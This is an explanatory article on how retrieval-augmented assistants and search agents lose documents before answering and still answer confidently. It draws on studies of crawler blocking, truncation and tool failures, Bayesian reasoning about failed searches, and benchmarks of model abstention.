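# Confident AI answers from incomplete evidence

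## How material goes missing before a model answers

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants like ChatGPT, learns from a very large body of text and then answers questions. Many questions concern text that was missing from its training data or barely appeared there, such as a company's contracts, this morning's news, or the manual for obscure software. Developers therefore let the model look things up. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and gives the best-matching passages to the model, which writes its answer from them. A *search agent* is a model that runs the searches itself. It issues a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer.

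All of these systems get from documents to an answer in much the same way. The *corpus* is the whole collection the system is supposed to answer from. Software turns the corpus into an *index*, a searchable copy, usually after stripping out the formatting and cutting each document into short passages called chunks. A search picks a few passages from the index. Those passages and the question make up the *context*, the text the model is given. If the context does not settle the question, the model can *abstain*, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence is not enough. It can also give a *memory answer*, which comes from its training instead of the context.

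Documents can drop out at every step before the model starts writing. A *silent gap* occurs when relevant material is missing from the context and nothing in the context reveals the loss. Ordinary search tools easily produce such gaps. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that a search tool returns its top few passages even when the index holds no answer, so a failed search looks the same as a successful one.

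### The missing amendment

In a hypothetical case, a company sets up an assistant to answer staff questions about its contracts. One supply agreement originally let either side leave with 60 days' written notice, but three years later the two sides signed an amendment that raised the period to 90 days. Whoever set up the assistant indexed the folder of signed contracts, but nobody added the separate folder that held the amendments.

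An employee now asks how much notice the company must give. The search finds the termination clause, and the model answers 60 days after reading it, citing the clause. The citation is correct, but the company relies on the answer and sends its notice a month late.

Even a careful reading of that context would not have prevented the error. The context is "sufficient" in the technical sense, since it holds enough information for a definite, plausible answer. The gap is *unrecognizable* because the context seems to settle the question, and only the missing document would overturn that answer. The gap would be *recognizable* if the search had instead returned a letter that refers to "the notice period as amended" without giving the number. A careful reader would notice that the number was missing, and would look for the amendment or abstain.

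### Missing evidence and misused evidence

A model can also go wrong with a document it did receive, because the document may be false or the model may fail to use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines the second problem in tests where models check a fact sheet against web pages and must name the outdated line. Repeating the question after each page the model opened fixed 16 of 61 failures for one small model, qwen3-8b, and 11 of 34 for another, gpt-oss-20b. Repetition can help in these tests because the page is already in the context, but it would not help the contract assistant.

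Outdated documents are harder to classify, because an old version often arrives in place of the right one. For *LayerRAG-Bench*, Shams (2026) built a synthetic set of company policies and deliberately broke the pipeline in several ways, one of which gave the model a document from the wrong session. In one such task, the correct answer was 45 days, but the model answered 30 days, matching the document it received. Of 2,160 runs with this fault, about 78% produced a wrong answer that matched the retrieved text. Such a case counts as a silent gap whenever the right version was in the corpus but never reached the context, as with the supply agreement.

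### Where the losses happen

| Stage | What drops out | What the model receives instead | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Pages nobody fetched, or whose owners bar crawlers | Other pages on the subject, from more open sites | The crawler's operator, from the fetch log |
| Cleaning and text extraction | Passages that a filter takes for boilerplate; table cells and captions | The rest of the document, often with no mark at the cut | Anyone who compares the index with the source |
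| Permissions | Files closed to the person asking; sites an administrator excluded | Passages from the files that remain open | The administrator |
| Index updates | Documents added or revised since the last update | The old version, or nothing | The index's operator, from the indexing dates |
| Search | Passages below the cut, or passages no query asked for | The top few matches, relevant or not | Almost nobody, without checking the corpus itself |
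| Truncation | The end or the middle of a long text | A fragment, sometimes with a notice | The developer, if the system stores the full text too |
| Tool calls and uploads | Records a tool did not return; images inside a file | An empty or partial result that looks like success | The tool's provider; a user who has the original file |
| Unopened files | Files an agent could have read and did not | The files it opened | Anyone who checks the log of file reads |

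### Pages that never enter the corpus

The simplest loss occurs when documentation never enters the collection, because no improvement in search can then recover it. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada, 2026) describes work on MateriApps, a portal for materials-science software that the University of Tokyo's Institute for Solid State Physics maintains. The crawler, which fetches web pages for the index, obtained no outside documentation for 62 of the portal's 336 applications. One entry listed no official site or manual. For the other 61, the crawler could not fetch a page or the pipeline kept none.

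Worse, a failed fetch can be recorded as a false fact. In an earlier and smaller catalog by the same team, the program requested each software project's README, the standard introductory page. If the request failed because of a server error or a limit on requests, the program recorded that the project had no README and lowered its quality score. An index built from such records would give a model evidence that a README didn't exist when the program had only failed to retrieve it.

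Site owners also keep crawlers out deliberately. Most use robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, but compliance is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among the sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, while 9.1% of the misinformation sites did. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. A system that respects these files therefore loses a larger share of reputable reporting than of misinformation.

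That 60% overstates the loss for live answers, since many of the barred crawlers gather training data rather than fetch pages when a user asks something. An analysis by the firm BuzzStream, reported by Search Engine Journal, found that 71% of 100 top US and UK news sites block at least one crawler of the second kind, called a retrieval bot. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, which covers about 500 publishers, gives lower figures for individual crawlers. It found that 24.8% bar ChatGPT-User and 20.0% bar OAI-SearchBot, two of OpenAI's crawlers for live use, while 38.1% bar GPTBot, its training crawler. Blocking is less common outside the news. In the broader sample of *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), only 6.5% of websites barred ChatGPT-User, not much above the 4.0% that barred Google's ordinary search crawler.

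Some news outlets allow one AI company's crawler under a licensing deal and block the rest, so two assistants may be missing different stories from the same week. A new block does not remove copies collected earlier. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) reports that many chatbots kept returning content from test websites after the researchers had taken the sites offline or blocked all crawlers. An assistant can therefore have a site's old pages but lack its newer ones.

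### The catalog that deleted its own manuals

Raw pages contain menus, cookie notices and repeated footers, so developers write rules to remove them before indexing. Even a sensible rule can empty part of an index, as the MateriApps project shows.

Two software packages had each been registered twice on the portal, so the crawler collected their official documentation twice. A cleaning rule then discarded passages that appeared under more than one registration. This was reasonable, since text shared by several applications is probably boilerplate, and documentation specific to one application should appear only once. But the rule removed every copy, so the documentation for both packages was lost.

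The crawled data contained 22 installation pages for one of the two packages, but the index contained none. Seventeen passages about the package survived, compared with 183 after Yoshimi and colleagues corrected the pipeline.

Their benchmark missed the defect because it counted a usage question as answered whenever the search returned any passage from the right application. A README passage for the package was still in the index, so the score did not drop when the manual went missing. The fault surfaced when a real user asked how to install the package, and the search correctly narrowed to that package but found no installation pages. Nothing had crashed, and the loss of about 166 passages was too small to notice in an index of about 49,500. A count of passages per application might have revealed it, and the team now lists monitoring at that level among its next steps.

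Text extraction, the step that turns a web page into plain text, loses material less noticeably. Hua, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tessera*, followed the evidence for 5,883 questions from Wikipedia pages to the model. For each question, a grading model quoted the fragments of the page that supported the answer, and the team then searched for those fragments at every stage. Extraction lost 1% of the fragments from ordinary paragraphs, but 16% of the table cells, 40% of the figure captions and 44% of the table captions. One question was who produced *Willy Wonka and the Chocolate Factory*. The page lists two producers in its information box, but the extracted text kept the label "Produced by" and lost both names. The model answered "Mel Stuart", the director, whose name appeared a few lines above. The gap was recognizable in principle, because the label had an empty cell beside it.

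### Closed files and late updates

Workplace systems leave some documents out on purpose. According to Microsoft's documentation for the index behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, a search returns only content the user already has permission to open. The index also omits archived mail and archived material from SharePoint, the company's file-sharing service, and it does not support shared mailboxes. Administrators can exclude whole SharePoint sites, which Microsoft suggests only for sensitive material such as payroll. These rules are reasonable, but they mean that two colleagues can ask the same assistant the same question and receive answers based on different sets of files, with no sign of the difference in either answer. If the legal department had locked the amendments folder, the employee asking about notice would still have read "60 days".

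How much anyone can learn about such a loss depends on where the filter acts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes, among other designs, a filter that checks labels stored with each passage during the search, and one that removes forbidden passages after the search but before the model sees them. The book rates the later filter as the weakest for security, because the store has already returned a passage the user isn't allowed to see. But the later filter is better for detecting gaps, because the software has the matching passages and could record that something relevant existed that the user isn't allowed to read. The earlier filter excludes those passages from the search, so it has nothing comparable to record.

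New material can also be missing because it hasn't been indexed yet. According to Microsoft, changes to a document already in the index take effect immediately, but new documents on shared SharePoint sites are indexed daily. Someone who uploads an amendment in the morning and asks about it at noon may get the answer that was correct the day before. Because the file is visible in its folder, that person can reasonably assume the assistant has access to it.

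### The top few passages

Search systems are designed to discard nearly everything. Every passage takes up room in the context and costs money to process, so a typical system passes on only a handful. Hua and colleagues gave the model three chunks per question. The quoted evidence reached the model for 59.5% of the questions that the source page could answer. That figure somewhat understates the system's performance, because for another 20.3% the quoted fragments did not appear word for word in any stored chunk, though most of the paragraph text among them had survived in a slightly different format. The loss is clearer for the 16.5% of questions whose evidence was intact in the index but did not reach the model. For 500 of these questions, the cut to three chunks removed the evidence. For 362 it never made the list of 100 candidates, and for 110 it was dropped between those two stages.

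For 92.7% of the questions, at least one of the ten best chunks came from the right page. To measure how much the missing evidence mattered, the team took 715 questions for which a single stored chunk held all the evidence but the model had not received it. When they replaced the third chunk with that one, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 78.5%. Using a different chunk from the same page changed accuracy by only 2.1 points, so the gain did not come just from adding more text from the right page.

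The starting figure of 49.1% means the model got almost half of these questions right without the complete evidence, presumably from partial evidence or from memory. Anyone who scores only the final answers would credit the search for those correct answers.

Other losses have little to do with relevance. Large indexes save time by comparing a question with only some of the stored passages, so they can miss a match. When a Japanese index for MateriApps grew from about 20,000 to about 73,000 passages, the share of test questions with a hit in the top five fell from 100% to 95%, and a wider search setting raised it to 99%. A search agent can also fail to look for evidence it needs. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) distinguishes evidence that the search tool cannot reach from evidence that the agent never searched for. When agents kept a running list of unresolved sub-questions, missing-evidence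 failures on a benchmark of multi-step questions fell from 382 to 234 with the same search tool and corpus, so the tool could already reach much of the missing evidence. But the agents also abstained more often and more often declared sub-questions resolved too early, so correct answers did not rise by as much as these failures fell.

Operators have trouble seeing any of this from the answers. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), by a team that works on such systems at JPMorgan Chase, gives the example of a question about a central bank's latest decision. The answer draws faithfully on the policy statement and the main news story, but omits the new economic projections, the press-conference transcript and the recorded dissents, which are all in the same corpus. Standard quality measures compare the answer with the retrieved passages, so it scores well. To find the omission, someone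 would need to know every document relevant to the question, which is impractical in an index of 100 million passages that changes all day.

### Cuts inside a document

A system can find a document and still pass only part of it to the model. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults in Linux systems from detailed activity records. Its harness, the code that passes tool results to the model, cut every long result at a fixed number of characters. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the space available to the model. Because the data always came in the same order, the harness kept cutting the same parts. In the cut results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls and a neighboring list in 99.3%.

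The agent named 40 to 55 of 60 culprits when the evidence was in the list that survived, and 0 to 24 of 60 when it was in the other list. When the team put the cut back in a controlled test, the agent still named the right culprit in all 15 runs, though it needed 68 tool calls instead of 53. The culprit in that test was so active that it also showed up in other tables. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that a cut does harm when the agent has no other way to find the answer, and they leave open how much of the original difference in accuracy it caused.

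Software can notify a model when it truncates text. In 600 runs of coding agents, *TurnCost* (2026) counted 518 results with a notice that the software had removed text. When the notice also explained how to recover the text, 76.9% of the agents' next actions narrowed the query. When it did not, 44.0% did, though this figure comes from only 50 cases. The runs do not show whether the agents then found the missing text. Of seven agent frameworks that Sehgal and colleagues inspected, one keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output and another deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters, both without regard to the text's structure. The team also found one component that cuts by whole lines and includes a notice of the cut.

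Consumer and office products make similar cuts. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the first 110,000 tokens (word fragments) of a long upload go into the context and the rest goes only into a search index. OpenAI warns that these details may change. Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses* says that Copilot sometimes uses only the beginning of a document, depending on the task. Amendments often sit at the back of a contract file, so putting them in the same file as the contract would not fully solve the problem for the company in the example.

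### Failures that look like results

Agents get much of their evidence from other programs, through interfaces known as APIs. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent near-identical queries to a commercial people-search service. A search for the job level "vp" returned 28,417 people, while the same search with "vice_president" returned no people and no error. An agent that receives the empty result cannot tell whether there are no such people or the service did not recognize the term. The service also ignored a company-size filter written with a hyphen and returned 160,884 people, exactly as many as with no filter. Several of the researchers work for Monid, the intermediary they used to reach the services, and their live tests cover only services available there.

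Partial results cause the same confusion. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, describe an interface that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports on as "the records", as if they were complete. They confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 biology tools, 52 in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. The researchers searched for likely failures and then tested them, so the figures show where losses occur but not how common they are. How a model responds to a loss, including whether it invents the missing value, is a separate question.

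Uploads fail in a similar way, though the file name on the screen makes it look as if they succeeded. In ChatGPT Enterprise, images inside a Word file or a slide deck do not reach the model. OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* adds that charts are kept when a PDF is attached to a conversation but lost when the same PDF is stored as a project file, because the system then reads only the text. The user has the original but would need to know this rule to notice what is missing.

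### Files left closed

Some agents receive a folder and a tool for opening files. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) compares this arrangement with one in which the prompt contains every file in full. With the tool, an agent can open the files that seem relevant and skip the rest. This helps when the skipped files are distractions, as they were in those tests, but if one of them is a needed amendment, the agent misses it without any sign that something is missing. The test system logged every file the agent opened, so a later reader could list the ones it skipped. Such omissions are easier to detect than most other losses of material before a model answers, provided that the system keeps a log and someone reads it.

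Even when a model opens a file, the contents may not reach the answer. The Linux agent divided its work among several workers, each with a limited number of steps, and a separate phase wrote the final verdict. In one series with 554 workers, 51% stopped exactly at the limit, and 98 reported nothing. The verdict phase could not distinguish a worker that had searched and found nothing from one that ran out of steps before reporting its findings.

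## What a failed search should do to belief

When a search for a document finds nothing, either the document does not exist or the search missed it. How strongly one should believe the first explanation depends on *p*, the chance that the document exists, as judged before the search, and *r*, the chance that the search would find the document if it exists.

Say a company has 1,000 supply agreements like the one in the contract example, and 600 of them have an amendment that changes the notice period, so p is 0.6. The search finds four out of five amendments, so r is 0.8. If someone runs the search for every agreement, it finds 480 amendments and misses 120. It also finds nothing for the 400 agreements without one. So 120 of the 520 failed searches, or about 23%, missed a real amendment.

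The general rule comes from the same count. The chance that the document exists and the search misses it is p(1 − r), and the chance that there is no document to find is 1 − p. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives:

chance that the document exists after a failed search = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

This is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and it assumes that the search never returns an amendment that does not exist. A tool that always returns its top few passages still fails if none of them is the amendment.

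### When the folder may not be in the index

In the contract example, nobody had indexed the amendments folder, so r is zero and the formula gives 0.6, the same as before the search. The employee has learned nothing from the empty result, however good the search software is.

Usually the person asking doesn't know whether the folder is in the index. If there is a 90% chance that it is, r becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the chance that an amendment exists falls only to about 0.30. The failed search is also weak evidence that the folder is missing from the index. It raises that chance from 10% to about 18%, because the search always fails if the folder is missing but fails only 52% of the time if the folder is there.

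Searching again helps less than one might expect. The table starts with a 0.6 chance that an amendment exists and shows how that chance changes after repeated failed searches. It assumes that each new query independently has an 80% chance of finding an amendment that is in the index.

| Chance that the index holds the folder | After one failed search | After two | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|
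| 100% | 0.23 | 0.06 | close to 0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Even these figures are optimistic, since a second query often misses a document for the same reason as the first. Rewording can help if the first query was badly worded, but not if the document is in a folder that nobody indexed.

### The search for Flight 447

Search planners use the same rule at sea, where a wrong value of r can be expensive. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people aboard. Crews on two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. French accident investigators then asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck might still be. The analysts represented the possible locations with 75,000 points and lowered the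 probability of each according to the chance that the earlier searches would have found a wreck there (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*).

The team spent much of its effort estimating those chances. It capped the sensors' detection rate at 0.9, because manufacturers' and operators' figures had proved optimistic in past searches. It then assumed that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of detecting at least one within range. If they always survived or failed together, the chance was 0.72. The team gave more weight to the second case and used 0.77.

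The analysts went further for the air and surface search, allowing a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. This capped r at 0.3 for that search, even in places the aircraft had covered well. They made this allowance because crews had found no debris for almost six days, which seemed very unlikely under the team's assumptions.

Because the team also doubted the beacons, it drew a second map on the assumption that neither had worked. In April 2011 searchers found the wreck within a week, in a high-probability part of that second map that the listening ships had already covered thoroughly. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a full battery, it gave no signal, so the chance of hearing the beacons had probably been zero rather than 0.77.

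Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out that area because ships had already covered it. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agrees that a single calculation should have covered both where the wreck was and whether the beacons worked. The contract example is a small version of such a calculation, in which one failed search changes both the chance of an amendment and the chance that the folder is in the index.

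### Gaps that no reader could spot

The formula helps someone who looks for an amendment and finds none. The contract assistant never looked for one, because the clause it found seemed to answer the question.

In the recognizable version of the case, the letter mentions "the notice period as amended". This shows that an amendment exists, so p is 1. The formula then gives 1 for any search that could have missed it, so a failed search is no reason to doubt that the amendment exists.

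A model can't recognize every gap from the context it receives. For example, one company never amended its supply agreement, and its index holds every contract document. Another company signed an amendment that its index lacks. If an employee at each company asks the same question and the search returns the same clause, the same model receives exactly the same context in both cases.

The model's answers may vary from run to run, but the chance of each answer depends only on the model and its input, which is the same at both companies. If it answers "60 days" 95% of the time at the first company, where that is correct, it must also do so 95% of the time at the second, where that is wrong. Training it to abstain half the time at the second company will also make it abstain half the time at the first. A more capable model has the same limit if it has only the context to go on.

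A model can still correctly estimate how often such gaps occur. Suppose 100 companies produce this same context and 30 of them have a missing amendment. The right confidence in "60 days" is then 70% for each company. A model that reports 70% is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, but it cannot identify which 30 answers are wrong. It could also answer "60 days, unless a later amendment changed it", which is true for all 100.

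Telling the two companies apart requires information that differs between them. An administrator might know that the second company's amendments folder is missing from the index, or the employee might remember signing an amendment. The model might have seen the amendment in training, though that is unlikely for a private contract. Another search for "amendment" would not help, because it would find none at either company. A list of indexed folders would help only someone who also knows which folders exist.

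### When "not found" may mean "no"

For some collections, it is reasonable to treat a failed search as proof that something does not exist. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) called this the *closed-world assumption*, under which a program treats a basic fact as false if it cannot prove it from the database. His example is an airline database that lists every flight. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a user can conclude that it does not connect them. Under the opposite *open-world assumption*, the user would not know whether it does.

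Reiter illustrates the difference with a database of four teachers and three students. It records four teacher-student pairs, and two of the teachers teach student B. When asked who does not teach B, a closed-world program returns the other two teachers, while an open-world program returns nobody because the database records only who teaches whom. Recording the negative facts as well would mean entering the eight pairs that do not hold, and in a large database the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones.

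The closed-world assumption saves that work, but Reiter warns that it presumes total knowledge of the subject. It can also contradict the database. Suppose a file records that either the March or the June amendment changed the notice period, but not which. A program can't prove that either amendment changed it, so it concludes that neither did, which contradicts the file. Reiter proved that a consistent database avoids such contradictions if none of its rules has this "one or the other" form.

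The closed-world assumption sets r to 1 in the formula. A failed search then reduces the chance that the document exists to zero for any p below 1. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, a review of Reiter's paper, Imielinski (1999) describes the closed-world and open-world readings as equally reasonable ways to interpret a database. Which reading suits a particular archive depends on how people maintain it. If amendments take effect only once the legal department enters them in a register, a search of the full register can justify the answer "no amendment". The contract assistant in effect treated a folder of signed contracts as such a register, but a search of that folder could not justify the answer.

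### Why it matters which documents are missing

The share of a company's files in an index is a poor guide to r when the missing files have something in common. If a company has 10,000 files and the index is missing only its 60 amendments, the index holds 99.4% of the files, but a search has no chance of finding an amendment, so r for an amendment is zero.

Statisticians have a similar problem with incomplete data. *Missing at Random* (Rubin, 1973) observed that most articles on missing values assumed the values were "missing at random" and ignored what had caused the gaps. Values are missing at random if, given the data that remain, the chance of this pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) showed that for an analyst to ignore the cause in Bayesian calculations, the data must be missing at random and the quantities that govern the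 gaps must be "distinct" from the one being estimated, which roughly means that learning about one gives no information about the other.

Suppose 60 of 100 supply agreements now require 90 days' notice, and a manager asks what share do. If a disk fault destroys 30 agreements at random, along with any amendments to them, about 42 of the remaining 70 will require 90 days, which is still 60%. Statisticians call such data *missing completely at random* because every agreement had the same chance of being lost.

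Other losses can be uneven but correctable. Older agreements might be missing more often because their scans are unreadable, but a register may still list the year of every agreement. If the losses within each year are random, the manager can calculate the share for each year and weight it by the number of agreements signed that year. But if the amendments folder is missing from the index, all 100 agreements appear to require 60 days, so the answer is 0%, and the manager can't correct it from the remaining files.

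Reputable news sites also block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, so an assistant that treats the pages it can reach as a fair sample of the web will give misinformation too much weight.

### How people handle missing evidence

People often adjust too little for missing evidence, even when someone has told them about it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978. Students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 failures had each cause. One group saw the full diagram, which had six named causes and a category for all other problems. A second group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Both groups read that the named causes probably did not cover everything.

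Students with the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "other" and 39% to the three causes missing from the shortened diagram. Students with the shortened diagram should therefore have put about 46.8% under "other", but they averaged 14.0%. The professional mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Those with the shortened diagram put 21.5% under "other", while the answers of those with the full diagram implied that it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but by these figures the mechanics made about 41% of the needed adjustment and the students about 16%. The comparison is based on only 29 mechanics in total.

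Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, made the gap even more obvious. In their first experiment, 137 students read summaries of six legal disputes and predicted how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the researchers reminded them for each case that the jurors had more information. Students who read only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3.

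The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The range averaged 10.4 votes for students given one side's arguments and 11.1 for those given both. The students with less information were slightly more confident, although their predictions were no more accurate.

In a later experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half the students, before they predicted the vote, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the predictions of students who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students who were asked rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so the bias seems to have come mainly from not thinking about the other side at all. Afterward, 60% of them said that seeing both sides would have made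 them more confident.

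## Answers from passages that do not contain the answer

The simplest test of how a language model handles missing evidence gives it one question and a fixed set of passages that lack the answer. The model cannot search again, so it can abstain, answer from memory or guess. SQuAD 2.0, a reading test from 2018, included questions whose answers were not in the accompanying passage. RGB, a 2024 test of RAG systems, used the term "negative rejection" for declining to answer when no retrieved passage contains the answer.

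### When a context is sufficient

A passage can be closely related to a question without answering it. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore asked whether the context holds enough information to construct an answer. They define context as *sufficient* if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace.

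A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. If the question is what country Ali lives in and the context includes only the fact that he lives in Paris, it is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. An answer may take several steps of reasoning, as long as the context contains the information needed for each step.

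The definition does not involve the correct answer, so a program can apply it in a running system, where nobody knows the correct answer yet. For the same reason, a context that supports a wrong answer can count as sufficient, as the contract assistant's context did.

To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues used a language model as an automatic rater. They first labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, choosing hard cases in which the context often named the person or thing in the question without answering it. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels, compared with 87% without the example. Simply checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text reached 81%, but a running system could not do this because it would not have the correct answer.

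On Musique, a standard test whose questions each require two to four linked facts, the rater labeled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient to answer the question.

### Fewer abstentions, and many correct answers

When Joren and colleagues gave models retrieved passages, the models abstained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. These rates cover all the questions, including those the passages did answer, so part of the fall was an improvement. But when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, every model still gave many wrong answers where it should have abstained.

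The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to memory, since the models got many of the same questions right with no passages. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and a few came from errors by the rater. In other cases the passages contained part of the necessary information and the model filled in the rest. For example, one question was who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this was a video game and Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

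A system that abstained on every insufficient context would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's label with the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer was right. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict the risk of error from the two, and the system abstained when that risk was too high. Whoever runs the system chooses the cutoff, so a medical service could have it answer fewer questions to make fewer mistakes.

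Adding the rater's label to the model's own estimate raised accuracy by 2% to 10% among the answers that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models gave. The largest gains came from Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. On Musique, where Gemma got only 18.4% right, the label did not help. *Sufficient Context* also describes training models on examples whose answer was "I don't know". The retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

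*SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a later method that checks whether each passage supports or refutes a proposed answer. The method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, including disagreement among the passages, and answers only if the result is high enough. Neither method would have stopped the contract assistant, because its passage did support "60 days".

### What newer models do

The models in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, many of them newer, on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. A search gave each model five passages from a copy of the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. That copy contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features that the wiki documented only later.

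One question asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The right answer is 4, but the pages retrieved from an out-of-date wiki covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B made the closed-world assumption that an item missing from the pages does not exist, and said that copper horse armor was not a recognized part of the game and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a *premise denial* and count it as a failure, because the model had no basis for saying that the item did not exist.

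The models correctly abstained on an average of 17.1% of the 300 questions when given no passages and 56.4% when given five. The rise was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

The two studies counted abstentions on different sets of questions, so this result may not contradict the earlier one. Joren and colleagues included all questions, while Thakur and colleagues included only those the model should not have been able to answer from either the passages or its training. Abstention rates before the models received passages also differed greatly. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question at that stage, so prompt wording and question type probably matter too.

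Even when given passages, the models in *DeclineCraft* failed to abstain properly on more than two-fifths of the unanswerable questions. Correct abstention rates ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off, but Gemini also held back on answerable questions, attempting only 78.7% of them. Gemma 4 31B balanced the two better, abstaining correctly on 83.3% of unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of answerable ones, though the researchers had also used that model to check the benchmark's questions.

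Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. Related material made missing answers harder to detect. Each question came with a short scene, such as a player jumping a horse over a fence, and removing the scene raised the rate of correct abstention for all ten models tested. Supplying ten passages instead of five lowered the average rate.

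Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, had already found that model size made almost no difference. They ran 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Many of these questions are unanswerable because they rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion, not because a passage is missing. The questions with "underspecified context" come closest to a silent gap. The team made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

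No model was reliable across the datasets. Rates of correct abstention ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about famous unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing patient details. An automatic judge identified abstentions and matched human labels in 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics, where their accuracy had improved. They often invented the deleted information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) likewise reports that models may recognize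 that a question lacks information and still answer it.

When a model has passages to read, turning on reasoning can either raise or lower its rate of correct abstention. In *DeclineCraft*, it raised Qwen3 8B's rate from 35.0% to 63.4% and lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 83.3% to 65.0%.

Systems also do poorly in fact-checking, where they can return a verdict of "not enough evidence". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

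### Removing the right option

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from the choices rather than from a passage. In 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every other choice was wrong. GPT-4o chose the new option 38.2% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 36.8%, Mistral-7B 23.8%, GPT-5 19.2% and LLaMA-3 15.6%.

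GPT-5 had been the most accurate of the five models on the original questions, so better medical knowledge did not lead to more abstention. It was more cautious in its stated confidence, though, as 18.6% of its replies were both wrong and given with confidence above 80%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

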